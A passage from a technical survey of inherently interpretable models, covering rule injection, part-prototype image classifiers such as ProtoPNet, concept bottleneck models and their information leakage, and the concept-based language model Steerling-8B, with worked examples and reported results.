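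The splice-junction rules came from experts, but the census rules came from a decision tree that Garouani and colleagues had fitted to the training data. The network could have learned everything in those rules from the same examples. The gain on the census data may come from steering the network away from accidental patterns, but it isn't evidence for the value of expert knowledge.

From KBANN in the 1990s to recent work, rules have helped most where examples were scarce. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) added rules to networks that predict how a sequence of recorded events will turn out. On a small set of sepsis cases, the F1 score rose by 5.23% for one type of network and 1.83% for another. On a much larger set of traffic fines, it rose by only 1.1% and 0.38%.

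### What an obeyed rule explains

Garouani and colleagues argue that injecting rules removes the need for explicit explanations, because users can be confident that the network will consistently follow them. But they report only accuracy and running time, not how often the trained network followed the rules, so their results don't establish this. The pendulum network shows why that rate has to be measured.

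Even if DeepCTRL always followed the blood-pressure rule, the rule would explain only one aspect of the network's behaviour. A doctor would know that a higher reading can't lower a patient's predicted risk, which is useful and easy to check. But she still couldn't tell why the network gave one patient a risk of 70% and another, with the same blood pressure, a risk of 40%. The rule encoder wouldn't help her, because despite its name it produces a list of unlabelled numbers, as the data encoder does.

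## Rewarding image classifiers for recognising parts and prototypes

A designer can reward a network directly for learning interpretable representations, rather than for obeying rules as DeepCTRL does. Image classifiers are a good example because a person can look at the pixels that activate a unit inside the network and judge whether they show anything recognisable, such as a beak or a headlight.

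Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks. Each layer contains filters, small pattern detectors that the network applies at every position in the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Early filters tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger patterns. Ordinary training does not encourage each filter to respond to only one pattern, so a late filter may respond to both a cat's head and its legs.

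### One filter, one part

*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) added a loss that pushes each filter in the later layers to respond to one class of animal, and at only one place in the image. The loss needs no labels for body parts.

The method compares each feature map with a set of templates, one for every position on the grid. Each template is highest at its own position and falls with distance. On an 8 by 8 grid, its values are proportional to 1 at the peak, 0.5 one step away, 0 at two steps, −0.5 at three and −1 everywhere further out. One extra template is negative everywhere and represents the absence of a part. The method measures fit by multiplying the feature map and the template cell by cell and adding up the results. A map with one compact peak fits one of the templates well, but a map with strong responses at both the head and the legs fits them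 all badly, because at least one response falls where the template is negative.

The loss for each filter is

filter loss = −(mutual information between its feature maps and the templates)

Mutual information is high when it is clear which template a feature map matches. Lowering the loss therefore reduces uncertainty about whether the image shows the filter's own class and where the part is. The network also multiplies each feature map by its best-matching template and sets negative results to zero, which enforces the "one place" requirement by keeping responses far from the peak out of the next layer. Only the loss encourages filters to meet the "one class" requirement.

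Zhang and colleagues tested the filters on animal photographs in which people had outlined the body parts. In VGG-16, a standard network, the average filter overlapped sufficiently with its best-matching part in 49.5% of images before the change and 77.0% after it. Some of that gain probably comes from the masking, which removes scattered responses before the overlap is measured.

The effect on accuracy depended on the task. When the network only had to decide whether a photograph showed a particular animal, accuracy fell in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. The largest fall, from 98.66% to 95.39%, more than tripled the number of errors. When the network had to tell several animals apart, accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 8.0 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear filters early in training make later learning easier, but the modified networks also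 had an extra layer, which may explain some of the improvement.

A person can now see that the network detects, say, a dog's head. But the layers that turn this detection into an answer are ordinary ones, and the filter loss doesn't make them easier to interpret.

### ProtoPNet: this looks like that

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) made the last step readable too in *This Looks Like That*. Their network, ProtoPNet, classifies a photograph by comparing patches of it with patches of training photographs, called prototypes. The main experiment used ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species.

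A convolutional network first turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and each of the 49 patches, and converts it into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The tiny constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype. Suppose there were just two species with two prototypes each, that ε is 0.0001, and that the closest patches gave these invented distances:

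| Prototype | d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, wing | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| Brewer's sparrow, wing | 1.00 | 0.7 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the clay-coloured sparrow scores 7.6 and Brewer's sparrow 3.1. Converting the scores to probabilities gives the clay-coloured sparrow about 99%. Removing the wing match would lower its score to 4.6, so the displayed comparisons are part of the computation that produces the classification.

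Training starts with three terms in the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ₁ × (distance to the nearest prototype of the right species) − λ₂ × (distance to the nearest prototype of any other species)

Both are squared distances from the prototype to the closest patch in each training photograph, averaged over all the photographs. The λ₁ term, the clustering loss, pulls at least one patch of every photograph towards a prototype of the species it shows. The λ₂ term, the separation loss, pushes all of the photograph's patches away from the prototypes of other species.

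At this point a prototype is only a list of numbers, so it can't be displayed as an image. Chen and colleagues therefore replace it with the numbers for the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, and can then display that patch. They prove that if the prototypes move only slightly in this step, confident correct predictions stay the same. Finally, they retrain the weights in the last sum. These start at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for the others, and a penalty drives the negative ones towards zero. Without the penalty, the network could classify a bird as one species because it doesn't resemble another.

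### Accuracy on birds and cars

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the plain network, using cropped photographs of birds:

| Base network | Plain | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

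ProtoPNet improved accuracy for only the two weakest networks, and its best result was 2.1 points below the best plain network's. On 196 models of car, the difference was at most 3 points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% on birds and 91.4% on cars, close to the best systems of the time. This takes about three times as much computing, and combining three plain networks would probably have raised accuracy too.

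### When similar patches don't look similar

The final sum is easy to follow, but an ordinary convolutional network computes the similarities in it. If a person can't see why two patches count as similar, the explanation gives no further reason.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, changed photographs of birds by amounts too small to see, at most about 3% of each pixel's range. ProtoPNet still classified the species correctly, but it matched the prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach. In a test on 200 photographs, they could move at least one of the five best matches to the wrong place in 99.5% of cases with one base network and 93.0% with another. Training the networks to resist such changes cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

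A second experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues is more worrying in practice, since nobody is likely to tamper with bird photographs. They applied JPEG compression, a common way to shrink image files, to the photographs of half the species. The trained networks classified 80% to 82% of test images correctly when photographs of the same species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% when none were. The networks had learned to use traces of the compression, but their explanations showed only heads and wings. A hospital that collects scans of sick and healthy patients from different machines could have the same problem. Compressing training images at random brought accuracy on uncompressed photographs back to between 76% and 78%, though some of the odd shifts in similarity remained.

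Prototypes can also fail to represent parts. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) retrained several of these designs and concluded that ProtoPNet mostly learned low-level image characteristics. Removing poor prototypes afterwards made little difference.

### Do prototypes help people catch mistakes?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested ProtoPNet and three other methods with 950 online participants, 50 in each study. When participants saw a single prediction with its prototypes, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With Grad-CAM's post hoc heatmaps, participants accepted 67.2% of the wrong predictions, so prototypes may have made people a little less likely to accept errors.

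In another task, participants saw explanations for four species and had to pick the correct species. When the network had classified the photograph correctly, they chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% with Grad-CAM, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' ratings of how similar the patches looked did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's scores.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues' study hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by species, which is not how such networks use them. This is a fair criticism of the test, but Kim and colleagues had simplified the display after pilot studies because a full explanation has ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights. An explanation loses some of its advantage if people can use it only in simplified form.

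Participants still liked having explanations. To choose a model without them, they wanted it to be 6.2 points more accurate for a low-risk task and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. ProtoPNet loses less accuracy than that on birds and cars. But people who accept more than half of a network's mistakes may be overestimating how much its explanations help them.

Experts may do better than online volunteers, but there is little evidence so far. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, found only one such study with clinicians, in which ten of them estimated fetal age from ultrasound scans. Seeing the predictions of a model based on ProtoPNet cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, but adding the prototypes brought no significant further improvement. With only ten participants, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

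### Repairing the accuracy

Later designs have largely removed the accuracy cost. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, compare several of them with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more modern plain network:

| | Birds | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 84.2% | 87.8% | 91.0% | 85.3% | 95.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 86.1% | 80.9% | 77.4% | 92.1% |
| OPAL | 85.6% | 90.3% | 92.8% | 86.9% | 96.1% |

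OPAL fixes its prototypes before training by reserving five feature maps for each class. All the maps compete for a limited amount of activation at every position, and only the strongest position in each map counts towards the answer. OPAL doesn't need the clustering and separation losses. Across nine base networks and five datasets, it matched or beat the plain network in 39 of 45 comparisons and never fell more than one point below it.

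An ablation suggests that readability does not explain the gain in accuracy. Carretero and colleagues kept the reserved maps but removed the competition and the single-position rule, which together tie the answer to particular patches. That version still beat the plain network by an average of 1.3 points across the five datasets, compared with 1.6 for the full design. OPAL drops the step that turns each prototype into a real training patch. It illustrates a prototype with patches from several images that activate the same map, so "this looks like that" no longer literally describes the calculation.

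### Keeping the evidence inside the patch

Even a sensible-looking match can mislead, because the numbers for a patch may depend on pixels outside it. The problem is worse in vision transformers, which mix information between all the patches of an image. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) measured this by making several prototype networks process each highlighted region alone. The accuracy of a transformer version of ProtoPNet on birds fell from 82.9% to 42.6%. Part of that fall reflects unfamiliar inputs, but retraining the network's last layers on isolated regions only raised accuracy to 54.3%. Even with a part painted over in a uniform colour, the network gave that part 83.7% as much credit as before.

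Their replacement, IsoPartFormer, divides the bird into six parts without using part labels and processes each part separately. It also scores each of the 15 pairs of parts, and the prediction is the exact sum of these scores. Its accuracy on birds was 91.9%, against 92.6% for the same model with unrestricted mixing. Across birds, cars and aircraft, and with two sizes of base network, the restriction lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points. The credit given to a part now had a rank correlation of 0.94 (where 1 means identical order) with the effect of removing it, compared with 0.34 for the best rival.

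The parts are also more consistent. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced a consistency score, based on whether a prototype matches the same body part in different photographs. ProtoPNet scored 2.5 out of 100 in tests by Tomczyk and colleagues. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) builds prototypes by clustering the features of large pre-trained networks. This method scored 63.0, and IsoPartFormer scored 67.8.

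It is less clear that IsoPartFormer's more faithful explanations are much more useful to people who don't know birds. In a pilot study, 33 participants picked the right species out of four 43.4% of the time with IsoPartFormer's explanations and 40.4% with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The only significant difference Tomczyk and colleagues report is between IsoPartFormer and another part-based method, with which participants were right 25.3% of the time.

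### Attaching a name to a direction

Prototypes and part filters have no names until someone looks at them, whereas Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) choose the names first in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*. They replace one of a network's normalisation layers, which keep its numbers on a common scale, with a layer that also removes the correlations between those numbers and then rotates the result so that examples of a chosen concept, such as "airplane", score highly on their own axis. They claim that this doesn't hurt accuracy, and their figures for recognising types of scene support them. After one more pass through the training data, the accuracy of four standard networks changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 points. Such small changes are unsurprising, because the operation mostly rearranges information that later layers can still use, and each run named only three axes.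 This also limits the explanation, because the network can use all the unnamed axes, whereas concept bottleneck models force a prediction to pass through named concepts. The names can also mislead. In an early layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, and a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on it than on the "bed" axis.

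## Predicting through named concepts: concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named concepts from its input, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resized one layer of an ordinary network so that it had one number per concept, and added a loss that pushes each number towards the value people gave that concept. They tried this on two tasks. One was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was telling apart 200 species in the bird photographs that ProtoPNet also used, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

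### One X-ray and one correction

Suppose a knee model has only two concepts, and that its last step is a weighted sum with these invented weights:

grade = 0.2 + 0.7 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs

For one X-ray, the concept predictor gives 1.1 for narrowing and 1.5 for bone spurs, so the predicted grade is 0.2 + 0.77 + 0.60 = 1.57. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is only a flaw in the image. She sets that concept to 0, and the model recomputes the grade as 0.2 + 0.77 + 0 = 0.97. She can make this correction without knowing the true grade. If the true grade is 1, the correction reduces the error from 0.57 to 0.03.

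The calculation also explains the last step exactly: without the spur, the grade would have been 0.6 lower. It doesn't explain why the concept predictor found a spur, because the predictor is still an ordinary image network.

### Two losses and three ways to train

Training uses one loss for the concepts and another for the answer:

concept loss = Σⱼ (predicted concept j − true concept j)²

task loss = (predicted grade − true grade)²

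If the true values in the example are 1 for narrowing and 0 for spurs, the concept loss is 0.01 + 2.25 = 2.26 and the task loss is 0.57², or 0.32. For yes-or-no concepts and bird species, the logarithmic loss from the loan example replaces the squared errors.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining these losses:

- Independent training fits the concept predictor to the true concepts, and separately fits the last step to predict the answer from the true concepts.
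- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, then fits the last step to its predictions. The eye-scan system worked this way, with tissue maps in place of concepts.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by lowering task loss + λ × concept loss. With λ at 1, the total in the example is 2.58.

### Accuracy, and the gain from corrections

| Training | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misclassified |
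|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the X-rays to match the ordinary network. The task suits the method unusually well because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On the bird task, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and the other two models' error rates were more than six points higher.

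The bottleneck reduced errors when the backgrounds of the images changed. Koh and colleagues trained models on images in which each bird species appeared against its own kind of background, then tested them with the backgrounds swapped between species. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck model misclassified 48.2%. Attributes such as wing colour occur in many species, and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background is less useful for predicting them.

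To measure how much corrections help, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also improved accuracy on the birds, though a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. No radiologist or birdwatcher took part, so these gains assume an expert who never gets a concept wrong.

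Correcting concepts helped independently trained models most, because their last step had been trained on true concept values. A jointly trained knee model with λ at only 0.01 got slightly worse when its concepts were corrected. Its last step had evidently learned to use the values in the concept layer as something other than measures of the named concepts.

### How a concept score carries extra information

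Most of these models pass on soft concepts (scores such as 0.10) rather than hard concepts (yes or no). Soft concepts allow leakage, in which a concept's score carries information beyond the concept's meaning.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed this with handwritten digits. A model had to classify digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct answer for both concepts was always no. A model that used only the meaning of the concepts would be right 50% of the time, but theirs was right 69% of the time.

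For example, a 9 might get a score of 0.10 for "is a 4" because it looks a little like one, while a 0 might get 0.001. Both scores mean "no", but the last step can learn that scores near 0.10 tend to go with odd digits. A soft score reflects how far the image lies from the boundary between yes and no, and that distance varies with features unrelated to the concept. In the experiment, both concept scores tracked the main direction in which the images differed, which alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

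Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept predictor without odd/even labels, so information about the answer leaked into the concept scores even though training did not reward it. Joint training does reward leakage, because any information about the answer in the concept scores can lower the task loss. In another test, the answer was "yes" when at least two of three unrelated quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. The true values of those two concepts give an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two concept scores also carried information about the third quantity.

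In the knee X-ray models, a concept's name can badly mislead a reader about what its score measures. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models with one concept at a time. The best prediction of the grade from a concept's true value alone had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. For one concept, the error was 0.80 using the true value and 0.44 using the model's score, so most of what made the score useful was information unrelated to the named concept. Independently trained models had errors close to those for the true values.

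*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a more recent test that works on any model of this kind. The test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that the names lose their meaning, and then retrains the model. The paper counts any accuracy above chance after the shuffle as leakage.

### What hard concepts cost

Rounding every concept score to yes or no removes most of the leak. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports tests on artificial data whose concepts were designed to be useless for the task. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores but fell to about 50% with rounded ones, as it should with useless concepts. Some information can still leak through rounded scores. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together describe an image in some detail.

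The price depends on how much the concepts say about the answer. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared three hard and three soft designs with an unrestricted network on three sets of photographs:

| | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts | 72–73% | 9–10% | 52–70% |
| Soft concepts | 70–74% | 71–75% | 80–83% |
| Unrestricted network | 73% | 77% | 89% |

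PartImageNet has 158 object classes but only 40 concepts, each naming a part. A classifier given the true values of all 40 concepts reached only about 12% accuracy, so the hard models were already close to what the concepts allow. The soft models' accuracy of 71% to 75% must come mostly from information that the concept labels don't contain. A user couldn't tell this from the soft models' concept accuracy, which was 98% or 99%.

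Alshami and colleagues also measured leakage directly, by comparing how much information about the answer each score contains with how much the concept's true value contains. Hard models leaked almost nothing and soft models leaked more. The measure covers one concept at a time, so it can miss information spread over several scores.

### Why the bird results look better than they are

On the birds, hard concepts don't seem to hurt performance, but the labels make this test easier than it looks. To remove mistakes in the original annotations, Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same labels for 112 attributes. A correct list of attributes therefore identifies the species, and a network that recognises the species can fill in the whole list, including the colour of legs hidden behind a branch.

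Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the original annotations of individual photographs with the species-wide labels and found that they agreed only about 82% of the time. Classifiers given the original annotations identified at most 37.5% of the birds correctly, about half of what concept bottleneck models achieve. Only one person annotated each photograph, and people make mistakes, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit. But if a concept predictor matches the species-wide labels 95% of the time, its predictions can't reflect only what is visible in each picture.

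Saralajew and colleagues then built a model that computed each concept from a single small patch, which let them see where the evidence for each concept came from. The strongest patch was close to the right place for 80% of concepts about the head but only 18% of those about the body. The head is the best clue to the species, so the model often used it to predict the colour of the body, wings or tail. Training on the original annotations brought the two figures closer together, at 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

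Alshami and colleagues found similar evidence using artificial images in which a bird has one attribute that its species normally lacks. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance.

This weakens corrections as well as explanations. If the score for "red wing" is really evidence about the species, the last step learns to treat it that way. When a birdwatcher looks at the wing and corrects the score, the new value describes the wing's color, but the last step still treats it as evidence about the species.

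### Side channels and concept embeddings

When the concepts leave out something important, a designer can add a side channel, such as a set of unlabelled numbers alongside the concepts. Koh and colleagues warned that this makes it impossible to correct one concept cleanly, because the side channel may contain the same information. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) confirmed that correcting the concepts in their models with side channels had little effect on the predictions, although the models were accurate.

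Their alternative, the concept embedding, replaces each concept's single number with a list of numbers. For every image, the network computes one list for "the concept is present", c⁺, and another for "the concept is absent", c⁻. It also computes the probability p that the concept is present, and mixes the two lists accordingly:

c = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

If p is 0.1, the last step receives a mix of nine-tenths c⁻ and one-tenth c⁺. If an expert sees that the concept is present and sets p to 1, the last step receives only c⁺. During training, the method makes such corrections at random a quarter of the time, so that the last step learns to respond to them.

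Concept embeddings regained the lost accuracy. On photographs of celebrities, with only six concepts for 256 classes, they were about five percentage points more accurate than a network without concepts. They also responded well to corrections.

The user sees only p, but the two lists can contain anything that helps the prediction. When Saralajew and colleagues predicted the species from the visible probabilities alone, they got 69.7% right, compared with 76.9% for the full model. The gap grew to 15 points when they used the original annotations as training labels. They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. This lowered the concept's probability by an average of only 0.034, about twice as much as blurring a random area, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The model was therefore using information from the blurred part that the concepts didn't show.

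Concept embeddings tolerate a few wrong corrections better than plain soft concepts do. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this is because the "wrong" list still contains useful information about the answer. This limits the harm from a user's mistakes, but it also means that part of the prediction doesn't depend on whether the concept is present.

### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate, and people will not use it. The paper argues that the leaked information should stay separate from the part of the model that a correction changes.

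To encourage this, he adds the task loss computed with every concept set to its true value. The model then has to predict well from the corrected concepts and the side channel together. On the birds, with only 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 unlabelled numbers, this model reached 73.3% and improved further when concepts were corrected. An independently trained model without a side channel reached 47.6%.

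Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights each model used for each species. On average, the two models had 4.3 of the five in common, about as many as two copies of the model without a side channel. He concludes that if the model without leakage counts as interpretable, the other should too.

This shows that the named concepts still matter, but not that they account for the prediction. Five hundred small weights can together have a large effect, and most of the extra 26 points presumably come from information that the 22 names don't cover. A user of this model gets a true but partial explanation, with no indication of how much it leaves out in a particular case.

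Responding to corrections is also weaker evidence than it seems. In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 internal numbers in an ordinary network with true concept values during training, but never rewarded the network for predicting the concepts. Corrections then improved the network's accuracy, even though without corrections the numbers matched their concepts with an AUC of only 80.8%, compared with about 94% for the models with a concept loss.

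A low leakage score doesn't show that a model predicts from its concepts either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives a leakage score of 0.052 for a plain concept bottleneck and 0.098 for concept embeddings, from one training run of each. An "energy-based" design scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

When the concepts are informative enough, leakage can be reduced without lowering accuracy much. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes adding a penalty for leakage to the loss. In independently trained models, this cut leakage by 74% on one dataset and 46% on another, and lowered accuracy by about 2%. No penalty could cut leakage with so small a drop in accuracy on PartImageNet, where the true concepts support only 12% accuracy.

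### Letting other models supply the concepts

The bird dataset contains labels for 312 attributes in each of 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million human judgements. Few other tasks have data labelled in this much detail, so researchers have looked for ways to avoid the labelling.

One option is a post hoc concept bottleneck. The designer freezes a trained network, adds a layer that converts its internal numbers into concept scores, and trains a new last step on those scores. The new predictions pass through the scores, so despite its name, this is not a post hoc explanation in the sense used so far. The concept labels can come from a different collection of images or from a vision-language model. Examples of such models are CLIP, which measures how well a phrase matches an image, and Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around the things a phrase describes.

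In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) asked whether the resulting scores measure the concepts they are named after. They first replaced the concepts with meaningless random mixtures of the network's internal numbers. On a standard set of photographs with 100 classes, the named concepts gave only marginally higher accuracy than the same number of random mixtures. Enough random mixtures preserve nearly all the original information, and the last step can learn to recover it. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the names are right.

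They then used computer-drawn shapes, such as a red striped square, for which they knew every true concept. After training the concept layer, they tested it with two different last steps. One learned to predict the class from the concept scores in the usual way. The other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes, so it could succeed only if each score measured the concept it was named after.

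| Source of concept labels | Concepts correct | Accuracy, learned last step | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures showed when the last step was learned. With labels from Grounding DINO, the correct rule was barely more accurate than guessing, which is right about 3% of the time. The accuracy for its concepts, 85%, is probably so high because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a detector that misses nearly every concept present is still usually right.

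Random errors did little harm because they cancel out during training, but the concept layer learns systematic ones. If a vision-language model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the concept layer learns to label water as a boat. Flat shapes on a white background are an unfair test for Grounding DINO, which was trained on natural photographs. Its labels should be better on real images, but the experiment shows that if they weren't, accuracy would not reveal the problem.

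*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) tries to filter out bad labels before training. The language model GPT-3 proposes concepts for each class, and Grounding DINO searches the photographs for them and gives each match a confidence score. The method keeps only matches that score above a threshold. It uses a fifth of the original training photographs to set the threshold so that three average scores stay within chosen limits: how specific the concepts are to the right class, how well they cover the proposed list, and how little they repeat one another. In one example, the filter removed the label "yellow eyes" from a bird that didn't have them. The method also pastes image patches that show rare concepts into other photographs to provide more examples of those concepts.

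On the birds, this gave 75.5% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for an earlier method that also used Grounding DINO and 63.4% for one that used CLIP. On each model's worst species, accuracy was 25.0%, 20.0% and 16.7%, respectively. The method needs no human concept labels, and it mathematically guarantees that the three averages will stay within their limits on similar photographs.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the labels are true. All three scores use other trained models to compare phrases and images, so a mistake that those models share can pass the filter. For layers trained on a different collection of images, Schmalwasser and colleagues offer one check that needs no concept labels. The more easily a simple classifier can tell the two collections apart, the less the concept scores carry over, with a correlation above 0.9 in their tests. But their measure of systematic labelling errors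 requires the true concepts, so somebody still has to label a sample of images by hand.

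## A language model built around named concepts: Steerling-8B

The bird models used 112 concepts, but text can be about anything. A language model that predicts through named concepts needs a far longer list and a way to represent information the list leaves out.

Steerling-8B is a language model with about eight billion settings and 33,732 named concepts. Its developer, Guide Labs, offers the model through a product called Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in the system it is assessing. Almost all the evidence comes from Guide Labs, mainly from its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company has released the model's settings, so outsiders can run their own tests.

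Earlier models of this kind had a much narrower scope. For CB-LLM (concept bottleneck large language model, 2025), Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to define concepts for single tasks, such as sorting news stories into world, sport, business and technology. Hewitt and colleagues (2023) built "Backpack" language models, which give each token several separate, unnamed meanings. Some of the Guide Labs team had already put concept bottlenecks into models that generate data. Because no list of concepts covers everything, they added a second channel without labels, which Steerling-8B also has.

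### A concept list written by another language model

The researchers cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most about a paragraph long. They used an existing language model, Mistral Small, to describe each chunk with short tags. A passage about a Pokémon game, for example, got "gaming" and "shiny-mechanics". This produced 14 million different tags. An algorithm grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", and the researchers discarded incoherent groups. Mistral then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining group. After merging near-duplicates and adding a few labels for qualities such as tone, the researchers had their 33,732 concepts.

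A smaller network learned to apply these labels and tagged all 11 billion chunks of the training text. That avoided the millions of human judgements behind the bird dataset, but the labels fit the text only loosely. Mistral rated the fit at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 "moderately present". Mistral had also written the original tags and the names, so it was partly rating its own work. On small samples from the earlier stages, people gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did.

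The researchers also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that occur unusually often in chunks with that label. Nine people saw only these words, suggested a name, and rated how clearly the words pointed to a single concept. They rated the words as a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, as borderline in 27%, and as incoherent in 17%.

Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from:

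| Source of the name | Average fit, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library catalogue | 2.08 |

Mistral's names did at least as well as human ones in a study that covered only 0.1% of the list. The study compared the names with words in the labelled text and didn't involve Steerling-8B. It shows that "Mediterranean cuisine" would be a sensible name for a group of passages, but it doesn't show that the number with that name in the trained model responds to Mediterranean cuisine.

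### Splitting a prediction into three parts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, it computes a hidden state, which in Steerling-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, by multiplying each number in the hidden state by a weight for that token and adding the results. A token with a higher logit is more probable.

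Steerling-8B has an extra step just before the output layer. One small network estimates how strongly each named concept applies at that position. Another does the same for 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which have no labels and get whatever meaning training gives them. Each concept also has its own list of 4,096 numbers, its embedding. The model multiplies each embedding by the concept's strength and adds up the results, separately for known and unknown concepts. Whatever these two sums fail to account for is the residual:

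hidden state = known part + unknown part + residual

Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, it can process the three parts separately and get the same total:

logit = (w · known part) + (w · unknown part) + (w · residual)

Here w is the token's list of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, 3.0 and 1.0, and the token "olive" has the weights 1.0 and 2.0. Its logit is 3.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 2.0 = 5.0. With one concept of each kind and invented values, the split might look like this:

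| Part | Numbers | Contribution to "olive" |
|---|---|---|
| Known: "Mediterranean cuisine", 0.8 × (2.0, 0.5) | (1.6, 0.4) | 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4 |
| Unknown: an unnamed concept, 0.5 × (2.0, 1.0) | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 |
| Residual | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Total | (3.0, 1.0) | 5.0 |

Setting the cuisine concept to zero while keeping the other parts fixed lowers the logit by exactly 2.4, the kind of effect LIME could only estimate.

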